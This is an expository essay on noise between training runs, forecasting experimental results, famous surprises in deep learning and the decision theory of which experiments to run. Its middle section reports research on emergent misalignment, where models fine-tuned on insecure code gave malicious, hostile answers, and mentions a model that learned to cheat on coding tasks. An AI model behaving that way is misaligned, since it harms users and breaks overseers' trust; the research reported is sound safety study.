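In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so an early lucky success can change what it tries next, and results often vary more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times with each of two rewards. On one measure of behaviour, the runs that rewarded accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the runs that rewarded faithful reasoning scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. A team that ran each reward only once could have found either one better.

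*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one training run with a second seed. Scores differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Reinforcement learning is sometimes less noisy. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.5 points or less for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion.

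### The highest possible R²

Suppose each option's measured result is *Y* = *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is its average over many seeds and *ε* is the luck of one run, with standard deviation *σ*. A perfect forecaster predicts *μ*. Since luck is unrelated to *μ*, the variance of *Y* is Var(*μ*) + *σ*², and the forecaster's R² is

Var(*μ*)/Var(*Y*) = 1 − *σ*²/Var(*Y*).

If the options' true results have a standard deviation of 1 point and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest R² a forecaster can expect is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. If the team has already found the large improvements, the true results of the remaining options might have a standard deviation of only 0.25 points. With the same amount of luck, the limit falls to 0.2, so even a perfect forecaster would score poorly on these options if the team ran each one once.

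*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimated this share over five seeds for several effects of training data. It was 0.80 for the data's composition, 0.52 for its order and 0.20 for its arrangement, though the last was not distinguishable from zero. Such a limit also helps in interpreting Claude Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 on Bansal and colleagues' ideas. If luck caused a fifth of the variation in those results (the real share is unknown), 0.49 would be 61% of the predictable variation.

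A team can raise the limit on prediction accuracy by choosing a less noisy measure. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with a billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models also varied most between the last few saved versions of a single run. A team can therefore estimate which benchmarks are noisy from one training run.

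They then divided the spread of scores between different models by this noise. The ratio correlated at 0.79 with how reliably a benchmark's ranking of small models matched its ranking of larger ones, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted this well. On a set of mathematics problems, replacing the share of correct answers with bits per byte, measured on the correct answer's text, raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and the share of pairs that small models ranked correctly from 51% to 90%. But for the 90% figure, the larger models were also ranked by bits per byte, and a team may care more about how many problems the models solve.

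More questions do not always help. Heineman and colleagues got better decisions from 16 of the subjects in MMLU than from the whole test. Other researchers had found wrong answer keys in many of the noisiest subjects.

### What one run of each option shows

Suppose option A is truly better than option B by *δ*, and a team runs each once. The measured difference averages *δ*, and its variance is *σ*² + *σ*² because both runs contain luck. If luck follows a bell curve, A wins with probability

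Φ(*δ*/(*σ*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*.

To be surer, the team can run each option with *n* seeds and compare the averages, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to *σ*√(2/*n*). The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, the test finds a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, so the measured difference must be at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of size *δ* four times out of five, which requires *δ* to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. So *δ* = 2.80 × *σ*√(2/*n*), and therefore

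*n* = 2 × 2.80² × *σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 15.7 × *σ*²/*δ*².

| True difference | Better option wins with one run each | Seeds needed per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*σ* | 64% | 63 |
| *σ* | 76% | 16 |
| 2*σ* | 92% | 4 |

A team that only has to pick one option needs fewer seeds. If *δ* equals *σ*, a team that runs four seeds per option will pick the better one 92% of the time. Runs with different seeds can also happen in parallel, so with enough chips, extra seeds use more compute without making the team wait longer.

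Detecting small gains on a noisy benchmark takes far more seeds. When *σ* is 5 points, for example, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 98 seeds per option. Few teams can do that many runs for each idea.

Many teams accept a change if one run beats the old score by more than some threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this rule with a threshold of about 2*σ*, the size of a typical published improvement. The rule accepted about 10% of changes that made no difference and missed about 75% of real improvements. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times on a benchmark for speeding up training. The study estimated that a check with one seed would accept about one useless change in seven.

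### Getting more from each run

Extra testing can replace some of the extra training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the number rose to 500. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained agents to explore small grid worlds with 30 seeds, separates the variation in the agents' skill from the noise in testing them. For example, suppose skill varies by 3 points between seeds and testing on 25 maps adds an error of 4 points. The total variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so *σ* is 5, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per option. Testing on 100 maps reduces the variance from testing to 4, so 9 seeds are enough, but even unlimited testing would still require 6.

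Repeated runs also help less if they share an arbitrary choice. Bouthillier and colleagues found that if a team changed only the starting weights, the average of even 100 runs was no more reliable than the average of about two independent runs. The 100 runs shared the same data split and tuned settings, and averaging cannot remove the effect of chance in those. Changing everything except the settings gave a much more reliable average for the same amount of compute.

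Another method is to test several changes together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* trained 16 combinations of changes with two seeds each. It estimated the effect of each change by comparing the 16 runs that included that change with the 16 that did not, so every estimate used all 32 runs. The standard error was 0.0013, compared with 0.005 for a single pair of runs. A balanced set of combinations can separate the effects if the changes do not interact much, although Google advises testing one idea at a time.

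### When a forecast tells more than a run

Comparing two single runs gives an estimate of the true difference *δ* with an error of standard deviation *σ*√2. Suppose a forecaster predicts *δ* with an error of standard deviation *s*, and both this error and the chance variation in the runs are unrelated to *δ*. If *s* is smaller than *σ*√2, the forecast estimates *δ* more accurately than the runs do.

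For example, suppose *σ* is 1 point, *s* is 1.2 points and the true difference is 1 point. Choosing by the pair of runs gives the better option 76% of the time, and choosing by the forecast gives it 80% of the time. Averaging the two, with more weight on the forecast because its error is smaller, raises this to 86%. The average of *n* pairs of runs has an error of *σ*√(2/*n*), so the forecast is as accurate as 2*σ*²/*s*² pairs, or about 1.4 here. A forecast with an error of 0.5 points would be as accurate as eight pairs.

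This is possible because luck limits how well we can predict a single run, but not how well we can know the average over many runs. A team choosing a method to use many times wants to know that average. A forecaster that has learned from hundreds of single runs may also have averaged out much of their luck. A team that needs one particular finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, still has to accept the luck of that run.

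Forecasts can most easily match or beat the accuracy of actual runs where training is noisiest. When *σ* is 0.0036, comparing two language model runs gives the difference in loss to within about 0.005, and only narrow forecasting methods, such as the formula for learning-rate schedules, come near that. On a benchmark where *σ* is 5 points, the error in comparing two runs is about 7 points, which a forecaster could beat much more easily.

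However, a forecaster can have a small error without helping anyone choose. If all the true differences are tiny, for example, always predicting no difference gives a small error. Forecasts can also share a systematic error that remains however many are averaged, whereas the average of enough independent runs approaches the truth.

A team can check whether its forecaster predicts a measured difference better than repeating the experiment would. The difference measured in a second pair of runs would differ from the first with a variance of 2*σ*² + 2*σ*² = 4*σ*², so the repeat's typical error is 2*σ*. The forecaster is better if its typical error is smaller than that.

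The same reasoning applies to single scores, for which Jaffe and Sherburn measured a noise floor of 0.211. If luck follows a bell curve, a second run of the same experiment would miss the first score by √2 times that, or about 0.30. The best language model missed by about 0.41, so a repeated run would still have predicted the scores on those tasks more accurately.

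## Which deep learning results surprised the experts?

A surprising result contradicts what informed people expected, and differs from their prediction by more than luck would explain. Surprises are hard to confirm afterwards because people misremember their predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Later, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. This error, called hindsight bias, makes past experiments look more predictable than they were.

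The best evidence that a result was a surprise is a forecast somebody wrote down beforehand. A survey of people who have not yet heard the result is nearly as good. Most of the famous surprises in deep learning have neither, only textbooks and theories that implied a different result. That evidence is weaker because some researchers may already have doubted the textbooks.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

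In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then about 7%, and MMLU, the broad set of exam questions. The table compares the main forecasts for June 2022, and three forecasts for 2025 from a later survey, with the results.

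| Benchmark | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security) | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

Both results for 2022 were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters were overconfident as well as too low. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was bold. One forecaster, commenting on Steinhardt's review *AI forecasting one year in*, complained that the software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasters look worse than they were. A wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but the same forecaster thought the MATH result would very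 likely have been above their 95th percentile anyway.

The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, the model that overturned the first scaling laws, so one surprise partly caused another.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Two forecasts are limited evidence, but they suggest that people can learn from a large forecasting error.

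The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which judges the median forecasts mostly good, apart from Cybench. That verdict is slightly generous to the OSWorld forecast, because Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result from 66% to 73%, which left the median 13 points too low. The misses still tend to be in the same direction. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of how long a software task AI systems could complete, which already looked too conservative by early March.

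These surprises were about how fast scores would rise. Everyone involved knew which question to ask, and the forecasts predicted how far a whole field would get over months or years, not how one experiment would turn out.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-documented surprise from a single line of experiments is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures to invite to dinner, it might list leading Nazis. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, the interviewer put the rate of such answers at about 20% for questions chosen because they showed the effect well, and 6% for a set the team had fixed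 in advance.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, the senior author, described the survey in his announcement, reprinted in the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*. Participants read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Mixing in invented results was a good precaution, because asking about a single strange result would have given the answer away.

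Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Its ratings of surprise are also less informative than probabilities, because nobody can check whether results that these researchers call "highly surprising" come true 1% of the time or 20%.

After publication, many people wrote that they had expected the result. One of them, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect other preferences unpredictably. This was correct, but almost any outcome would have fitted it.

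The referees for *Nature* disagreed too. According to the published *Peer Review File*, one called the result "very surprising". Another thought it unsurprising because earlier research had found that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity, so training on a narrow dataset might switch off refusal everywhere.

That earlier research doesn't quite predict what happened, and neither does a 2023 finding that a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, though both were clues. A model that had merely stopped refusing would help users with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from models trained to accept such requests, and were malicious without being asked. They also got some misalignment by training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The misalignment from insecure code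 mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. A theory that anticipated the result should explain all of these findings.

### Four results that contradicted standard theory

No comparable survey exists for the older surprises, but the theories they contradicted are documented. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave 50,000 training images random labels, so a dog might be labeled a ship. A standard image network learned every label, but it classified only about 10% of new images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified about 86% of new images correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting.

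This was a problem for theories that explained good performance on new data by limits on what a model can fit. One such measure is Rademacher complexity. Give each of *n* examples a random label *σ*ᵢ of +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*ᵢ) be a model's answer, also +1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over many random labellings, of

max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ).

It is near 0 if no available model can fit random labels and 1 if some model always fits them perfectly. The theory bounds the gap between training and test error by a quantity that grows with this number. For networks that can fit any labels, the bound is too loose to rule out any result, so the theory could not explain why the network trained on true labels did well.

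According to later research, part of the explanation is that training favours simple solutions among the many that fit. Already in the 1990s, Peter Bartlett had shown that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number, and researchers had noticed that boosting, an older method, often kept improving on new data after it fitted the training data perfectly.

Textbooks taught that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model begins to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the error can peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again as more parameters are added. This pattern is called double descent.

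The peak follows from a short calculation for the simplest kind of model, a straight-line fit with many inputs. Suppose there are *n* examples and *p* parameters, the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, and the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose also that when several solutions fit perfectly, the model uses the one with the smallest parameters. The expected error caused by noise is *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* is below *n* − 1, and *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) when *p* is above *n* + 1. With 100 examples, this gives the following errors.

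| Parameters | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 parameters, only one solution passes through all 100 points, and it may need enormous parameter values to do so. With 1,000, many solutions do, and the smallest of them has much smaller values. Readers of the older literature could have known about the peak in test error, which *A brief prehistory of double descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traced back to papers from 1989 onwards.

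Grokking concerns training time instead of model size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on half of the entries in an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In one case the network had learned the training entries after about 1,000 steps but still failed on the test entries at 10,000. By textbook standards, this was overfitting that more training would not fix. After roughly a million steps, the network got nearly all of the test entries right. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that the researchers had left some runs going for days by accident. Terminating the runs early would have missed the improvement.

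*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) later analysed the internal workings of a network that had learned addition of this kind. The network had gradually built a general method while its test score was flat, and the score jumped as training removed the memorised answers. Theorists had already derived mathematically that simplified networks can improve rapidly after a long plateau, but those plateaus were in training error, so they did not imply that a network could memorise first and generalise much later.

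The most recent of these results is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A "student" model trained on the sequences then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Developers who filter training data normally assume that a trait cannot pass through text unrelated to it. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

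The team also proved a simple version of the result. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small change in parameters, Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output responds to each parameter. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the learning rate. The part of this step in the direction of Δ is proportional to

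Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. So a small step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A different starting model has a different *J*, and the argument fails.

This result also had a precursor. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to imitate a larger one on handwritten digits, but left every picture of a 3 out of the small network's training data. After they adjusted one setting, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

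### When a surprise shrinks

In 2025 Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards given for correct answers.

A model should learn nothing on average from random rewards. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem several times, and the attempts with above-average rewards become more likely while the others become less likely. If a coin toss sets each reward, a correct attempt is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. On a broad reading, the result seemed to mean that models could learn mathematics without any information about which answers were right.

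That interpretation did not last. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, reports that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. The review describes three competing explanations.

One possible explanation involves a limit on how far a single round of training can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a word with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Since the limit restricts unlikely words more than likely ones, random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

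Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably made the model's starting score too low, so some of the improvement may only make up for that low score.

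The third explanation is that the effect depends on how strong the model is. Some other models also gained, and the limit on word probabilities seems too weak to teach anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The paper also reports that its training problems were not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

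The question is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make an ability the model already has easier to use, which is a much smaller claim than the one that made the result famous. The researchers trained a model on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the two versions differed sharply in accuracy. They found the same pattern in a Llama model, so the effect may not be limited to Qwen.

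### Why surprising results are often wrong or local

Suppose researchers test 1,000 expected effects, of which half are real, and 1,000 unexpected ones, of which 2% are real. Their experiments detect 80% of real effects and give a false alarm for 5% of the others.

| | Real effects detected | False alarms | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Unexpected | 16 | 49 | 25% |

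The experiments are equally good in both rows, so the unexpected findings are less reliable only because fewer of the effects were real. In practice the gap may be larger, because people notice and publish surprising results more readily.

A surprising result can also be real but hold only in the setting where it was found. Researchers try many combinations of model, method and benchmark, and a combination with an odd feature, such as a model that has memorised the test, is more likely to give a striking result. The result attracts attention because of that feature, which also keeps it from applying elsewhere.

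Emergent misalignment also looked fairly local at first, but it turned out to be more general. The sceptical *Nature* referee pointed out that models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions only about 3% of the time or less. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* then reproduced the effect with other datasets in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some with only half a billion parameters. Evans (2025), in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. Anthropic later found something similar in a more realistic setting, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly.

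So the first report of a surprise is a poor guide to how widely it holds. Shao's 21-point gain was the larger of the two and came with a plausible mechanism, yet it was the one that shrank when the experiment was repeated on another family of models.

### Could a better theorist have predicted them?

Double descent and subliminal learning are the best evidence that such results can in principle be derived. The formulas behind the double descent table use mathematics known decades earlier, and the argument about Δ takes a few lines. A theorist who had asked the right question could have answered it, at least for simple models, without training anything.

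For emergent misalignment, the later theories are less convincing. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the misalignment was predictable from the original model. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more malicious answers to the closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

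This is useful, but it relies heavily on hindsight. The correlation of −0.73 uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, which nobody could have picked without the results. The method also predicts which questions will draw malicious answers only once a team knows to look for malice, and it would not have given anyone in 2024 a reason to look.

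A fairer test is whether knowing about emergent misalignment helps people or models predict new cases. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 questions of this kind, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. Seventeen leading language models answered them without special training. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it did not, the best model rated the first as riskier 65% of the time, and the worst did no better than guessing.

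A simple statistical model fitted to past outcomes reached 80%. It used a language model's assessment of the dataset, how often each fault had appeared in other experiments, and how often the fault appeared before fine-tuning. So the outcomes were partly predictable, but only with records of many finished experiments. The test measured faults with multiple-choice questions and used datasets of only about 1,000 examples, so its results may not apply to ordinary training.

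Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the changes. The correlation was 0.71 when the predictions came from the results of the same training on the other two models, and 0.58 when they came from instructing a model to show the trait, without training. A quick experiment therefore predicted the changes much better than reasoning did. Some changes were also the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

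In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a science that can predict such effects. These results suggest that this science is possible but does not exist yet.

### The question nobody had asked

The other position is that the most important experiments are those whose results nobody would think to predict, and that better theory doesn't help if nobody thinks to apply it to them.

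The history of emergent misalignment supports this. Evans told AXRP that his team found it "in a way by accident", with no theory prompting them to look for it. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour and wanted one more example, so they trained a model to write insecure code and tested whether it could describe this behaviour, which it could. They also asked it to rate how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a low score. Jan Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and began asking the model unrelated questions.

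Suppose the team had asked a good forecaster whether a model trained on insecure code would report that it writes insecure code, instead of training one to find out. The forecaster would have correctly said yes, and the team would have saved the cost of one run. But without a trained model to ask about dinner guests, the team would have missed the discovery, and no record of the forecaster's accuracy would ever show that loss.

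Grokking also came from runs that nobody meant to continue, but surprising results don't usually come from accidents. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used random labels to test whether existing theories could explain generalisation, and Belkin and colleagues investigated what happens beyond the point where a model fits its data. Both groups were good theorists who designed an experiment that could contradict a standard belief, which a forecaster that only answers questions would not have done.

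A list of famous surprises also cannot show how often surprises happen, because it leaves out the thousands of runs with unsurprising results. Jaffe and Sherburn found in TasteVal that most experiments are variations on known methods. A team probably loses little by not looking closely at each of these variations, but Betley's surprising training run also looked like one.

Broader questions can catch some of what a narrow forecast misses. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, instead of asking about one known fault at a time. In their data, a dataset's strongest push towards any fault correlated at 0.79 with the number of faults that appeared after training. If forecasters had been asked that question about the insecure code, they might have predicted misalignment without mentioning Nazis or dinner parties, but someone would still have had to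 suspect that code could affect a model's behaviour outside programming.

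## When is it rational to skip an experiment?

A team can be unsure of a result and still have no good reason to run the experiment. An experiment is worth running only if its result could change what the team does next, and if the improvement in that decision would outweigh the cost and the wait. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) showed how to calculate an experiment's value before running it, and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) helped establish the idea in decision analysis.

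### What a result is worth

Suppose a team is deciding whether to change its training method. The change gains 10 points if it helps and loses 15 if it harms, while keeping the current method gains nothing. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that the change helps. Adopting it without testing it first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points on average.

If the team could learn the truth first, it would adopt the change only when it helps, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The difference, 3 points, is the expected value of perfect information:

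EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *θ*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)].

Here *θ* is the unknown truth (the change helps or harms), *a* is the action (adopt or leave), *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the payoff, and E is the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by their present probabilities. The team chooses after learning *θ* in the first term and before learning it in the second. No test can be worth more than the difference between the two terms, which is 3 points, so the team can reject any test that would reduce the payoff by more than that to run, without checking its accuracy.

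Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the change helps or harms. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Test favours the change | Test opposes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Change helps | 72% | 8% |
| Change harms | 2% | 18% |

When the test favours the change, the team adopts it, which contributes 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 15 = 6.9 points to the average. When the test opposes it, adopting anyway would contribute 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 15 = −1.9 points, so the team leaves the system alone. The test raises the average from 5 to 6.9 points and is therefore worth 1.9. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information:

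EVSI = E_*z*[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *θ*) | *z*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)].

The inner average uses the probabilities after seeing the test result *z*, and E_*z* averages over the possible results. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves its expected net gain.

If the team is 95% confident that the change helps, adopting it at once has an expected value of 8.75 points. A test result against the change would lower that confidence to 68%. Adopting it would still be worthwhile, because the break-even point is 60%, where the expected gain (0.6 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 15). The team would adopt the change whatever the test showed, so it gains nothing by running the test.

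| Chance that the change helps | Best average gain without a test | Perfect information adds | The 90% test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 3.0 | 1.65 |
| 60% | 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 8.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The test is worth most at a forecast of 60%, where adopting and leaving are equally good, rather than at 50%, where the team is least sure of the answer. It is worthless above about 93% and below about 14%. These limits depend on the test's accuracy. A test that was right 99% of the time would still add 0.65 points at a forecast of 95%.

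### When the forecaster is overconfident

Now suppose the forecaster says 95% but is right only 80% of the time. Calibration tests often find this kind of overconfidence. Each untested change is then worth 5 points instead of 8.75, and each skipped test gives up 1.9 points, or 190 over a hundred such decisions.

Running the test would recover those points only if the team also corrected its starting confidence. A team that still believed the 95% would calculate a 68% chance of success after an unfavourable result and adopt the change anyway, although the real chance would be 31%.

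Miscalibration does harm when it moves a forecast across one of the limits, here 93% or 14%, and so changes the team's decision. If a stated 80% is really 70%, the team still runs the test and acts on the result, as it would with the right number. Teams use their most confident forecasts to justify skipping a test.

### The cost of waiting

To subtract drawbacks from benefits, a team has to measure both in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to switch to a new drug. The director can measure the benefit of switching by the number of patients cured, and the drawback of further trials by their effect on cures among participants. An AI team can likewise ask how many points of improvement it would give up to get an answer a day sooner.

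Suppose the team will replace its whole training method in 100 days, and the gain or loss from the change builds up evenly over that time. If the team waits *t* days for the 90% test before changing anything, it gains 6.9 × (1 − *t*/100) points on average. Adopting the change untested still gains 5 points on average.

| What the team does at 80% confidence | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Adopts at once and never tests | 5.0 |
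| Waits 40 days for the 90% test | 4.1 |
| Waits 20 days for the 90% test | 5.5 |
| Waits 2 days for a test that is right 85% of the time | 6.2 |
| Adopts at once and drops the change if a 20-day test opposes it | 6.5 |

Acting on the forecast is better than waiting for the 90% accurate test if the test takes 28 days or more, and better than waiting for even a perfect test if that takes more than 37.5 days. Better forecasts shorten the acceptable wait. If the team is 85% confident in its forecast, the 90% accurate test has to finish within about 16 days to be worth waiting for. At 90% confidence the limit is about 6 days, and at 95% the team shouldn't wait at all. A quick pilot can also be more useful than a slower, more accurate test, which is a reason to look at the first part of a run or at a smaller model.

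As the last row of the table shows, the team can run the test without waiting for its result. While the test runs, the team has to use one version or the other, and at 80% confidence the changed version is the better bet. Below 60%, it would keep the old version until the result arrived. Running the test in the background takes as much computing as waiting for it, but it catches most of the harmful changes.

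This works only if the team can easily undo the change. If adopting it means starting a month-long training run, most of the loss may have happened by the time the test finishes. The change is even harder to undo when other untested steps build on it.

### Choosing among many experiments

With many candidates and limited computing, a team also has to decide which experiments to run first. One rule is to run the experiment whose result is expected to improve the final choice most. Frazier and Powell studied this quantity under the name of the knowledge gradient:

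KG(*x*) = E[max over *i* of *μ*′_*i*] − max over *i* of *μ*_*i*,

where *μ*_*i* is the present estimate of option *i*'s gain and *μ*′_*i* is the estimate after running experiment *x*.

Suppose the best option so far has an estimated gain of 3 points. Option X has an estimate of 2.5, which a run would move to either 2 or 3. Option Y has an estimate of 1, which a run would move to 5 or −3 with equal probability. Running X can't raise the best estimate above 3, so its knowledge gradient is 0. Running Y raises the best estimate from 3 to 5 half the time, so its knowledge gradient is 1. A team that ran the options in order of predicted gain would run X first, even though only Y could improve on the current best.

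The knowledge gradient measures the value of only the next experiment, so it can miss the value of a series. In the worked example, one 90% accurate test added nothing when the team was 95% confident of success, so a team using the knowledge gradient would never run it. Two such tests with independent errors add 0.51 points, because two unfavourable results lower the chance of success to 19%, below the 60% needed. The team needs the second test only if the first is unfavourable, which happens 14% of the time.

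Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a rule that is optimal over the whole search, under strict assumptions. He imagines a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. Opening a box costs money and takes time, and in the end the searcher keeps only the best reward found. Each box gets a reservation price *z*, the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. It solves

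*c* = *β* × E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] − (1 − *β*) × *z*,

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *x* is the reward inside, and *β* is the value today of one point received when the result arrives. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

In Weitzman's own example, a company can develop either of two processes, or both, at an interest rate of 10% per period.

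| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher average saving. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and save the cost of alpha, whereas a good result from alpha is a weaker reason to start with it. The advantage is small, at 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha, but the order surprises most people. The rule also accounts for time, because a longer wait lowers a box's reservation price.

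When every success is worth the same amount *R* and time doesn't matter, an option's reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of testing it and *p* is its chance of success. The searcher then starts with the option that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose either of two changes would gain 10 points if it worked. One has a 50% chance of working and costs 3 points to test, and the other has a 20% chance and costs 1. Their reservation prices are 4 and 5, so the team should first test the change that is less likely to work.

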